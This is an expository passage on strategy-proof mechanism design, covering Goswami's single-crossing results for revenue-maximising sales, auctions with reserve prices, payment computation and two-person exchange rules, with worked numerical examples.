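To calculate expected revenue, the seller multiplies each payment by the share of buyers between the thresholds on either side of it, then adds the results. Suppose the preferences are θq − t and θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3. With the outcomes (0, 0), (0.6, 0.5) and (1.5, 1), 20 per cent of buyers pay 0.6 and 40 per cent pay 1.5, so revenue is 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72.

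Without the even chance, half of the buyers would pay 1.5 and revenue would be 0.75. The even chance brings in buyers with θ between 1.2 and 1.5, who pay 0.6 instead of nothing. But buyers with θ between 1.5 and 1.8 now pay 0.6 instead of 1.5, and the seller loses more on them than it gains from the new buyers.

Goswami considers individually rational mechanisms, which leave no buyer worse off than with (0, 0). He proves that for any fixed l of at least two, some mechanism maximizes expected revenue among those with at most l outcomes. He assumes that the preferences form a closed interval of a rich domain and that no single preference has positive probability.

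The seller chooses l bundles and the l − 1 thresholds between them. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and no payment needs to exceed the most that the highest buyer would pay for certainty. The choices must satisfy weak inequalities and indifferences, which still hold in the limit of any convergent sequence of choices. The set of possible choices is therefore compact. Revenue is continuous on this set, so some choice maximizes it.

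The argument requires a limit on what the buyer with the highest θ would pay. In the family θq − t/(1 + t), buyers with θ of 1 or more accept any price for the whole object. If θ is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, half of the buyers would pay any price, so the seller can always earn more by raising the price, and no mechanism is best.

A seller who limits the number of outcomes loses little revenue if the limit is high enough. Goswami's *Approximate Revenue from Finite Range Mechanisms* (2024) proves that, with a finite list of outcomes, a seller can get as close as they like to the revenue of any strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism.

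### When a single price is best

Under θq − t, one buyer and one price are enough. To see this, let θ₁, θ₂ and so on be the thresholds of a mechanism that starts at (0, 0) and ends with the whole object. At the threshold θₖ, q rises by some amount Δqₖ, and the payment rises by θₖΔqₖ. Everyone above the threshold pays this extra amount, so if Γ(θ) is the share of buyers below θ, revenue is the sum of

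Δqₖ · θₖ(1 − Γ(θₖ))

over all thresholds. The second factor, θₖ(1 − Γ(θₖ)), is what the seller would earn from a posted price of θₖ. The steps Δqₖ add up to 1, so revenue is a weighted average of the revenues from several posted prices, and it can't exceed the revenue from the best one. In the three-outcome example, posted prices of 1.2 and 1.8 would each earn 0.72, which is also their average.

Goswami instead derives the posted price from the hazard rate, which is the density of buyers at θ divided by the share above θ. It measures how quickly the seller loses the remaining buyers as the threshold rises. At an optimum, the hazard rate at each threshold must equal the slope of that buyer's indifference curves, 1/θ. Because 1/θ falls as θ rises, the two can be equal at only one θ if the hazard rate never falls, so the mechanism has only one threshold. With θ uniform between 0 and 3, the hazard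 rate is 1/(3 − θ), which equals 1/θ at 1.5. Goswami adds that under θq − t a single price is still best even if the hazard rate sometimes falls, as the weighted average shows.

He also considers the preferences θq − t² with θ uniform between 1 and 2, and finds that the best mechanism sells the whole object to everyone at a price of 1. This conclusion is correct, although his argument against adding a lottery varies its payment and probability separately when his constraints tie them together. If we treat t² as the payment, the preferences are quasilinear, so the average of t² can't exceed 1, the most a posted price can earn. The average of t can't exceed the square root of the average of t², so it can't exceed 1 either.

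But lotteries can help when the range of θ is wider, because buyers with low θ mind a small payment very little. With θ uniform between 0 and 3, the best posted price is 1, which earns 0.667. Adding the bundle (0.5, 0.4) gives thresholds of 0.625 and 1.25 and raises revenue to 0.688. The best mechanism has a continuum of outcomes and earns about 0.707. Buyers with θ up to 1.5 win with probability (θ/1.5)³ and pay about 0.47θ², while everyone above 1.5 gets the whole object for 1.06.

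### Several buyers

A mechanism for several buyers is strategy-proof exactly when each buyer has no reason to lie, whatever the others report. With the others' reports fixed, each buyer faces a one-buyer mechanism, and Goswami's two conditions apply to it.

The seller can't use the best one-buyer mechanism with every buyer, because she might then promise the same object to two of them. If buyers' preferences are given by θq − t² with θ between 1 and 2, for instance, two buyers would both accept a price of 1. Goswami therefore adds a restriction he calls lower-efficiency, which allows only the buyer with the highest preference to get the object. Each buyer then faces a one-buyer problem in which only preferences above the highest rival's matter.

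When each buyer's payoff is θq − t and the hazard rate of the distribution of θ never falls as θ rises, the result is an auction with a reserve price. The buyer with the highest θ wins if her θ is above the best posted price, θ*, and she pays the larger of θ* and the second-highest θ. If θ is uniform between 0 and 3, θ* is 1.5.

| Reports | Winner pays |
|---|---|
| 2.4 and 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2.4 and 0.9 | 1.5 |
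| 1.2 and 0.9 | no sale |

With two such buyers, the reserve price raises expected revenue from 1 to 1.25. In the first row, the seller can't charge only 1.5. If it did, a buyer with θ = 1.7 facing a rival with 1.8 would lose the object if she reported honestly, but could report 2.4 and buy it for 1.5, which is less than she values it.

Myerson derived the same auction in 1981 from virtual valuations. A buyer's virtual valuation is θ − (1 − Γ(θ))/γ(θ), where γ is the density of buyers. The object goes to the buyer with the highest virtual valuation, if that valuation is positive. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 3, the virtual valuation is 2θ − 3, which is positive when θ is above 1.5.

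The two approaches differ when buyers come from different distributions. Suppose one buyer's θ is uniform between 0 and 3 and the other's is uniform between 0 and 2. The second buyer's virtual valuation is then 2θ − 2. If their values are 2 and 1.9, their virtual valuations are 1 and 1.8, so Myerson's auction sells to the second buyer even though she values the object less. Lower-efficiency rules this out, so requiring it can reduce the seller's revenue.

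The seller can avoid the restriction when selling shares instead of a single object. If each of n buyers may get at most 1/n of the total, the seller can use the best one-buyer mechanism for each. Alternatively, it can serve the buyers in a fixed order and offer each one only what is left.

### The route through utilities

Myerson starts from utilities of the form θq − t and asks which rules for q allow payments that make honest reporting optimal. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) states his result that such payments exist if and only if each buyer's q never falls as her own report rises. If a buyer who reports 0 pays nothing, her payment is the sum of each increase in q multiplied by the θ at which it happens, or the corresponding integral when q rises smoothly. In the three-outcome example, this gives 1.2 × 0.5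 = 0.6 for the even chance and another 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for the whole object.

This formula also corrects the payments in the mechanism with a continuum of outcomes. An honest buyer's utility must rise with θ at the rate q, because a buyer with a slightly higher θ could imitate her and get that much more. In the counterexample, q is 0.5 at θ = 1.5, but utility rises at a rate of 1.67. If the buyer with θ = 1 pays nothing, a buyer who gets the good with probability θ − 1 must pay (θ² − 1)/2 for the mechanism to be strategy-proof. At θ = 1.5 this is 0.625, compared with 0.167 in the counterexample. This payment rule can't be derived from Goswami's two conditions.

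Myerson's approach also gives revenue equivalence. Dobzinski and Ron (2020) describe the general result in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*. In most domains with quasilinear preferences, once the other buyers' reports are fixed, any two payment rules that make the same allocation strategy-proof differ only by a constant for each buyer. The seller can therefore substitute the payments into the revenue formula and choose only the allocation.

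Revenue equivalence can fail when preferences aren't quasilinear. Suppose buyers have utility θq − t² and get the object if θ is at least 1. The seller can charge losers nothing and winners 1, or charge losers 1 and winners √2, about 1.41. Both rules are strategy-proof, although the second isn't individually rational. Winners pay 1 more than losers under the first rule, but only 0.41 more under the second. Goswami notes that we can still derive a formula for t², but the seller's revenue then contains the square root of an integral, which makes it harder to maximise. With finitely many outcomes, the seller can use the thresholds instead of this formula.

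Guesnerie and Laffont (1984) allow more general utilities than Myerson but assume that the utilities are differentiable and depend on one parameter. They study which piecewise smooth allocation rules can be strategy-proof. Their calculus covers schedules on which the outcome varies continuously, where monotonicity and continuity alone aren't enough.

Carroll (2012) asks when it is enough to check that nobody gains by imitating people with similar preferences. Goswami uses a related shortcut in his finite-range proof, but he checks neighbouring bundles instead of neighbouring preferences. Carroll's results also cover sets of preferences that have no linear order. One of his main assumptions is convexity, which for utility functions means that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in it. Goswami doesn't need this assumption, but he does need the buyers' preferences to be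 linearly ordered.

### Buyers who become poorer as they pay

A buyer with utility θq − t² is willing to pay less for the same improvement if she has already paid a lot. Suppose θ = 2 and the buyer can raise her probability from 0.5 to 1. She would pay up to 1 if she has paid nothing, but only 0.41 more if she has already paid 1. Economists call this a positive income effect, because a richer buyer is willing to pay more.

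Two papers from 2020 study such buyers. Baisa designs efficient auctions for several units of a good, using a one-parameter family of preferences that satisfies single crossing, so the parameter orders the preferences. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa characterise strategy-proof mechanisms without assuming single crossing. They use a monotonicity condition based on the payment at which a buyer is indifferent between two outcomes. Goswami points out that when the two outcomes are neighbours in his model, the preference that makes a buyer indifferent between them is the threshold preference.

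Kazumura and colleagues also consider goods that come in a finite number of qualities, and they assume that a best mechanism exists. Goswami explains why one may not exist. Suppose the qualities are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a regulator requires the seller to offer all three at strictly increasing prices and to sell each to some buyers. If a buyer's payoff is θq − t, with θ uniform between 0 and 3, revenue approaches 0.75 as the thresholds for buying the middle and top qualities both approach 1.5. Revenue reaches 0.75 only when the thresholds coincide, which leaves the middle quality with practically no buyers. The seller can therefore always do slightly better, so no best mechanism exists.

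### The cost of computing outcomes and payments

A rule may be strategy-proof and still take too long to compute. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Ron (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design in Single-Crossing Settings*, study this problem for buyers whose utility is their value minus their payment. They call a set of valuations single-crossing if a higher valuation never gains less from moving to a larger outcome. They prove that every monotone allocation rule has payments that make it strategy-proof if and only if the valuations are single-crossing.

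The price difference between two neighbouring outcomes is the smallest extra value that the larger one has for any buyer who gets it. A computer can find this difference by searching for the lowest valuation that would get the larger outcome, holding the other reports fixed. Because the valuations are in order, each run of the allocation rule can eliminate half of those remaining, so searching a million possible valuations takes only about 20 runs.

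Babaioff and colleagues apply this to auctions of many identical items. Finding the allocation with the highest total value is NP-hard even for two buyers with single-crossing valuations, so no fast method is likely to exist. A standard fast approximation rounds all values down to multiples of an amount that depends on the highest reported value. But this can break monotonicity, because the highest bidder makes the rounding coarser when she raises her report, and she may then lose items. Babaioff and colleagues give the highest bidders a bonus that grows with the rounding amount and outweighs this effect. Their mechanism is strategy-proof and can get as close as desired to the highest total value. Its running time, including the time to compute payments, grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy.

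They also construct an artificial goal that is much harder to approximate when the mechanism must be strategy-proof. There are two bidders, Alice and Bob, and each one's valuation has a numbered place in that bidder's order. If Alice's number is higher, she should get everything. If Bob's is higher, she should get one item and he should get the rest. If the numbers are equal, the best division contains the solution to a hard search problem, but giving everything to Bob counts as half a success. A fast algorithm can therefore give Bob everything when the numbers are equal. But then Alice gets one item when her number is just below Bob's and none when it is equal, so the rule isn't monotone, and no payments can make it strategy-proof. Any strategy-proof mechanism that guarantees even a small fraction of the best score must solve the hard problem, and this difficulty comes from the allocation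 rather than the payments.

Making honesty each buyer's best strategy can reduce a sale's total value more when buyers can't be ordered along one dimension. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes auctions of m different items in which an extra item is worth less to a buyer the more she already has. Strategy-proof mechanisms that ask only a polynomial number of questions about values can guarantee at most a share of the best total value that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. If the mechanism doesn't have to be strategy-proof, a fast method can guarantee a fixed share.

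When there are many outcomes, computing payments can take far more communication than computing the outcome, because the price of the largest outcome depends on every threshold below it. Dobzinski and Ron construct an example with two buyers and about 2ᵏ outcomes. The second buyer's private information sets the thresholds, and the first buyer's number then determines the outcome. The buyers can compute the outcome by exchanging about 2k bits, but stating the first buyer's payment takes at least 2ᵏ bits. For k = 10, that is about 20 bits for the outcome and at least 1,000 for the payment. When each buyer either wins or loses, there is only one threshold to find, and the number of bits needed to compute payments grows only polynomially with the number needed to compute the outcome.

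If buyers care only about their average payment, the seller can set payments without finding all the thresholds. The seller draws a random number z between 0 and the buyer's θ, then charges θ times the difference between her q and the q she would have got by reporting z. In the three-outcome example, a buyer with θ = 2 gets the whole object. She pays 2 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.1, which averages 1.5. This wouldn't work for buyers whose utility is θq − t², because an uncertain payment leaves them worse off than a certain payment with the same average.

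*Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms* (2024) considers networks of computers that calculate the outcome together, each communicating only with its neighbours. When each participant either wins or loses, any monotone algorithm of this kind can also calculate the payments, and the time needed grows at the same rate as for the outcome alone.

Bidders often can't see how a mechanism works and may want to check whether it is strategy-proof. Milionis and Pires study how many test bids this takes when bids come from a finite list. A single violation could occur at any combination of bids, so with n bidders and two possible bids each, finding it can take on the order of 2ⁿ tests. They therefore only try to tell strategy-proof mechanisms from those that would have to change in at least a share ε of bid combinations to become strategy-proof.

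They test the allocation by fixing every bid except one chosen at random, varying that bid and checking whether the bidder's allocation ever falls as her bid rises. The number of tests needed is roughly proportional to n/ε, and no other method can do substantially better. They can also check the prices with a similar number of tests, but the computing time may then grow exponentially with the number of possible bids. Their faster method uses more tests, and they leave open whether the extra tests are necessary.

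## Which trading rules does it allow when two people exchange two goods?

When two people exchange goods, both have hidden preferences and can lie about them, whereas in a sale only the buyers' preferences are hidden. Every unit of a good that one person gains in an exchange comes from the other.

Suppose Ann and Ben own one unit of good x and one unit of good y between them. Each person's endowment is the amount of each good they start with. A trading rule is a mechanism that divides the two units between them based on the preferences they report. It is individually rational if neither ever ends up with a bundle worse than their endowment, so either can refuse a trade.

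A bundle is now a pair (x, y), and both goods are desirable, so indifference curves slope downwards. This matches the earlier diagram if we treat the y that a person gives up as t and the x that they hold as q. Two bundles are diagonal if one has more x and less y than the other, and the one with more x is the larger. Preferences that are higher in the crossing order favour the larger bundle. Economists who study exchange usually call preferences classical if they are continuous, monotone and strictly convex. Strict convexity means that a mix of two equally good bundles is better than either.

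An obvious rule is to trade at the price where supply equals demand. Suppose Ann owns all the x and Ben all the y, one unit of each, and both have Cobb–Douglas preferences, with utility x^a · y^(1−a) for some a between 0 and 1. At any price, each spends a share a of their wealth on x. If a = 0.5 for both, one unit of x costs one unit of y, and each ends up with half of both goods. But if Ann claims that her a is 0.9, the price of x rises to 5, so she gets 0.5 of y for only 0.1 of x and ends up with (0.9, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

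The honest outcome in this example is efficient, meaning no other division would make one person better off without making the other worse off. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that with two people and two goods, no rule for classical preferences is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational (recalled in Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014, *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies*). A designer who wants honest reports and lets people refuse to trade must therefore give up some worthwhile trades.

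### Trade at fixed prices

Suppose the rule fixes a price of 1 in advance. At that price, Ann would like to buy 0.3 of x and Ben would like to sell 0.1, so they trade the smaller amount, 0.1. Ben gets his favourite trade. Ann would like a larger one, but a lie can only shrink the trade or cancel it, which would be worse for her. With strictly convex preferences, she likes the bundles on a straight line less and less as they move away from her favourite in either direction. If both want to buy or both want to sell, they don't trade.

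Barberà and Jackson (1995) showed in *Strategy-Proof Exchange* that when all classical preferences are possible, strategy-proof trade must, roughly speaking, take place in a finite number of proportions set in advance. In Goswami's geometric version of the result for two people and two goods, the outcomes of a strategy-proof and individually rational rule lie on at most two line segments.

With two segments, Ann's buying price for x can differ from her selling price. Suppose she can buy at 1 and sell at 1.5. If she values x at 1.2, she gains from either trade. Ben sells at 1 only if he values x at less than 1, and buys at 1.5 only if he values it at more than 1.5. He never wants both trades, so his preference determines the direction of trade and Ann can't change it by lying.

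Tierney (2021), in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, describes the result for n people with equal endowments. A rule that treats everyone alike and meets some further conditions has at most n − 1 prices, so two people have a single price. The number of people who want to buy determines which price applies. If buyers want more than sellers offer, the rule sets a common limit on how much each can buy, and it limits sellers in the same way if they offer too much. Barberà and Jackson found that such rules remain inefficient even when the number of people becomes very large.

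### Sharpening a preference without changing the outcome

Barberà and Jackson's proof relies on concavification, which replaces a preference R with another preference, R*. The indifference curve of R* through the chosen bundle z touches R's curve at z and bends upwards more sharply on both sides, so every other bundle that is at least as good as z under R* is strictly better than z under R. Economists also call R* a Maskin monotonic transformation of R at z.

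For example, let R have the utility function x^(2/3) + y and R* the utility function 1.2√x + y. Two of their indifference curves touch at (0.531, 0.344). At x = 0.216, R's curve is at y = 0.640 and R*'s is at y = 0.661. At x = 0.729, R's is at y = 0.190 and R*'s is at y = 0.194.

Under a strategy-proof rule, this replacement never changes the outcome. Suppose Ann gets z when she reports R and a different bundle w when she reports R*. If her true preference is R*, w must be at least as good as z, or she would gain by reporting R. But then w is strictly better than z under R, so if her true preference is R, she gains by reporting R*, which a strategy-proof rule doesn't allow. Ben gets whatever Ann doesn't, so his bundle stays the same too.

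A proof can therefore start from any outcome and replace either person's preference with one so extreme that they would refuse almost any other trade. Goswami and colleagues point out that several later proofs about exchange also rely on replacing preferences in this way.

In a single-crossing domain, no two different preferences have indifference curves that touch at a bundle with some of both goods, because two such preferences would also have curves that cross twice. For example, in the family of utility functions θ√x + y with θ above 0, the indifference curve through a bundle has slope −θ/(2√x). Different values of θ give different slopes at the same bundle, so the curves can't touch there.

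### What replaces the fixed price

In 2015, Goswami proved what strategy-proof rules look like without these replacements. His theorem applies to two people with classical preferences from a rich single-crossing domain, which has no gaps. Both people start with some of each good. The theorem covers rules that meet the following conditions:

- The rule is individually rational.
- It is continuous, so a small change in the reported preferences causes only a small change in the outcome.
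- Every outcome leaves both people with some of each good.
- The range, meaning the set of all possible outcomes, is closed.

Such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is what Goswami calls a generalised trading rule. The designer draws a curve through the endowment along which Ann's x rises and her y falls. The curve can bend, but each person's preferences along it must have a single peak on each side of the endowment, and at least one person's must have a single peak on the whole curve. That person's favourite bundle on the curve determines which side of the endowment they can trade on. On that side, the rule picks whichever person's favourite is closer to the endowment. If either person would rather keep their endowment than trade in that direction, they do not trade.

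Under such a rule, Ann and Ben each report only one number, the label of their preference. In the larger domain that Tierney studies, no finite list of numbers can describe every preference. He considers rules under which each person reports only finitely many numbers and, under some further conditions, again finds that the only possible rules are those with trade at fixed prices.

### Why the outcomes lie on one curve

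Goswami's proof first shows that any two outcomes are diagonal, meaning that Ann never gets more of one good without getting less of the other. Suppose instead that one pair of reports gives her bundle a, and another gives her bundle b, which has more of both goods. Both people's reports must differ between the two cases, because if only Ann's report changed, she would lie to get b instead of a, and if only Ben's changed, he would lie so that Ann gets a, which leaves him more of both goods.

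As with buyers in a sale, a higher report never gives a person less x when the other person's report stays the same. Suppose Ann's report is higher at b than at a, and let m be her bundle when she makes her report from b and Ben makes his from a. She has at least as much x in m as in a, so she has no more y in m than in a. Since she has more y in b than in a, she has less y in m than in b. If she had no more x in m than in b, Ben would do better under m than under b and would lie to get it. She must therefore have more x in m than in b, so Ben has less x under m than under b. Only Ben's report differs between m and b, so his report must also be higher at b than at a.

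If Ann sells x in b, Goswami uses continuity to raise both reports step by step while she still sells. Eventually her preference is so high that she would rather keep her x, which contradicts her right to refuse. If Ann buys x in b, she also buys x in a, because a gives her less y than she started with. Lowering both reports step by step then leads to a preference under which she would refuse to buy.

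The endowment is always a possible outcome. Because the domain is rich, it includes two preferences for which the endowment is already efficient, and since preferences are strictly convex, any other outcome would then leave someone worse off. The possible outcomes form an unbroken curve because the domain is rich and the rule is continuous.

Single crossing also means that each preference has only one peak on each side of the endowment. Every outcome on a given side is the favourite on that side for some preference in the domain. If another preference had two peaks on that side, some outcome c between them would be worse than both. The indifference curves of this two-peaked preference would then twice cross those of the preference that likes c best, which single crossing rules out.

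### A curve with a quantity discount

Goswami's example uses the domain θ√x + y and a curve on which x^(2/3) + y is constant. A person who can choose any bundle on this curve maximises θ√x − x^(2/3). At the best bundle,

θ/(2√x) = (2/3)/x^(1/3),

which gives x^(1/6) = 3θ/4, and so x = (3θ/4)⁶.

On the curve x^(2/3) + y = 1, a person with θ = 1 chooses (0.178, 0.684) and a person with θ = 1.2 chooses (0.531, 0.344), so the person with the higher θ chooses more x and less y. The curve is an indifference curve of the preference represented by x^(2/3) + y, which is outside the domain. Each preference in the domain is a concavification of that preference at its own peak on the curve.

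To turn this into a trading rule, suppose Ann starts with (0.216, 0.640) and Ben with (0.784, 0.360). The possible outcomes are the points on the curve that leave Ann with between 0.027 and 0.729 of x. At her endowment, Ann gives up y at a rate of 1.11 per additional unit of x. This rate falls to 0.74 by the point where she has 0.729 of x, so her terms improve as she buys more.

Each person's preferences have a single peak along the whole curve. Ann wants to buy if her θ is above 1.03, and Ben wants to sell if his θ is below 1.97. The rule gives Ann the median of three amounts of x: the amount she likes best, the amount Ben would most like her to have, and her endowment of 0.216.

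| Ann's θ | Ben's θ | Ann's favourite | Ben's favourite | Ann ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.531 | 0.360 | (0.360, 0.494) |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.178 | 0.360 | (0.216, 0.640) |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.178 | 0.124 | (0.178, 0.684) |

In the first row, Ben sells as much as he wants and Ann would like to buy more. In the second row, both want to sell, so they don't trade. In the third, Ann sells and Ben would like to buy more.

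In the second row, they miss a trade that would make both better off, in which Ann buys 0.05 of x for 0.05 of y. The curve doesn't contain that trade, and Ann won't pay 1.11.

### What goes wrong when all preferences are possible

The quantity discount stops working if Ann may have any classical preference. Suppose she values each unit of x above her endowment at 0.95 of y and each unit below it at 2. (A very slight curvature would make this preference strictly convex.) She refuses to buy 0.144 of x, which costs 0.146 of y and is worth 0.137 to her, but accepts 0.513, which costs 0.450 and is worth 0.487. Her favourite is 0.729, but with Ben's favourite at 0.360, the median rule makes her buy the smaller amount, so she would rather claim that she doesn't want to trade.

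No other strategy-proof and individually rational rule can have this range either, as concavification shows.

1. Suppose Ben values each unit of x he sells at 0.5 of y until Ann has 0.360, and at 0.95 after that. His favourite is 0.360, but he would rather sell until Ann has 0.729 than not trade at all.
2. Facing the Ann who wants a large discount, Ben could get 0.729 by claiming it as his favourite. The rule must therefore give him something at least as good as that, so they have to trade. Since Ann refuses small purchases, she ends up with at least 0.5.
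3. Now suppose Ann always wants more x, up to 0.729. She could pretend to be the Ann who wants a large discount, so she must also end up with at least 0.5.
4. But Ben can report a sharper preference, under which he values every unit beyond 0.360 at 10. An Ann whose favourite is 0.360 still gets it, so the Ann who wants more can get at least that much. Ben's right to refuse now excludes anything much larger. He gets almost exactly his favourite by lying.

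If the curve bent the other way, Ben would have the quantity discount and the same argument would apply with the roles swapped, so only straight lines avoid the problem. The domain θ√x + y contains neither the preference that makes Ann want a large discount nor the two preferences in Ben's lie.

### Efficiency remains out of reach

Single crossing allows more trading rules, but it doesn't make efficient ones strategy-proof. Goswami, Mitra and Sen proved that, for two people with preferences θ√x + y, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, meaning that the same person always gets everything. The result also holds for any domain of classical preferences that contains these. With three or more people, their proof also assumes that the rule is continuous on this family and that nobody can change what others get without changing their own bundle.

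This calculation shows the main obstacle when two people trade. Let Ann's parameter be α and Ben's β. If both keep some y, efficiency requires them to divide the x in the ratio α² to β². As in an auction, an honest person's utility must rise with their own parameter at a rate equal to the square root of the x they get. Each person's utility is therefore √(α² + β²) plus a term that depends only on the other person's parameter.

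But the two utilities can only add up to √(α² + β²) + 1, where the 1 is the available y, so √(α² + β²) would have to be the sum of a function of α and a function of β. For any such sum, the values at (1, 1) and (2, 2) would have the same total as the values at (1, 2) and (2, 1), but the totals are 4.24 and 4.47. The same mismatch occurs on any smaller range of parameters, so an efficient rule can't leave both people with some y throughout any such range.

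There is an exception if θ has both an upper bound and a positive lower bound. With θ between 1 and 2, the rule can always give Ann 0.2 of x and no y, and Ben everything else. Nobody can influence this outcome, so the rule is strategy-proof. It is also efficient, because Ann could only trade away x, and Ben never values x enough to give up as much y as she would ask for. But Ann will usually prefer her endowment, so the rule isn't individually rational.

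A similar problem arises with public goods, which everyone enjoys in the same amount. Goswami cites a 2008 theorem by Corchón and Rueda-Llano about an economy that can turn a private good into a public one. The theorem shows that even when preferences are single-crossing, no smooth rule is both strategy-proof and efficient if it always gives everyone a positive amount of both goods.

To see why, suppose utility is quasilinear, equal to θ√g plus the private good, where θ is α for one person and β for the other. Each unit of the public good g takes one unit of the private good to produce, so the efficient amount has √g = (α + β)/2. If a strategy-proof rule always chooses this amount, the two utilities must add up to (α² + β²)/4 + αβ plus terms that each depend on only one parameter. But the total utility available is only (α² + β²)/4 + αβ/2 plus a constant, and terms that each depend on only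 one parameter cannot cancel the extra αβ/2.

Cobb–Douglas preferences also form a narrow domain. *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents* (2018) notes that any two different ones satisfy the single-crossing property. With utility x^a · y^(1−a), the steepness of the indifference curve through a bundle is ay/((1 − a)x), which increases with a at every bundle. The domain with all a between 0 and 1 is also rich, so Goswami's theorem applies to it. But Hashimoto (2008) proved in *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on the Cobb-Douglas domain of exchange economies* that, again, only dictatorial rules are both strategy-proof and efficient for two people with these preferences.

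Hashimoto's result still holds when a is restricted to a short interval. *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with Cobb–Douglas preferences* (Momi, 2013) extends it to any local Cobb–Douglas domain and any finite number of goods. The constant rule from the bounded quasilinear domain isn't efficient here, because someone with Cobb–Douglas preferences and no y would give up almost all their x for a little y. *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Exchange on a Finite Set of Cobb-Douglas Utility Functions* identifies three Cobb–Douglas utility functions such that no rule on a domain containing all three is strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric between the two people.
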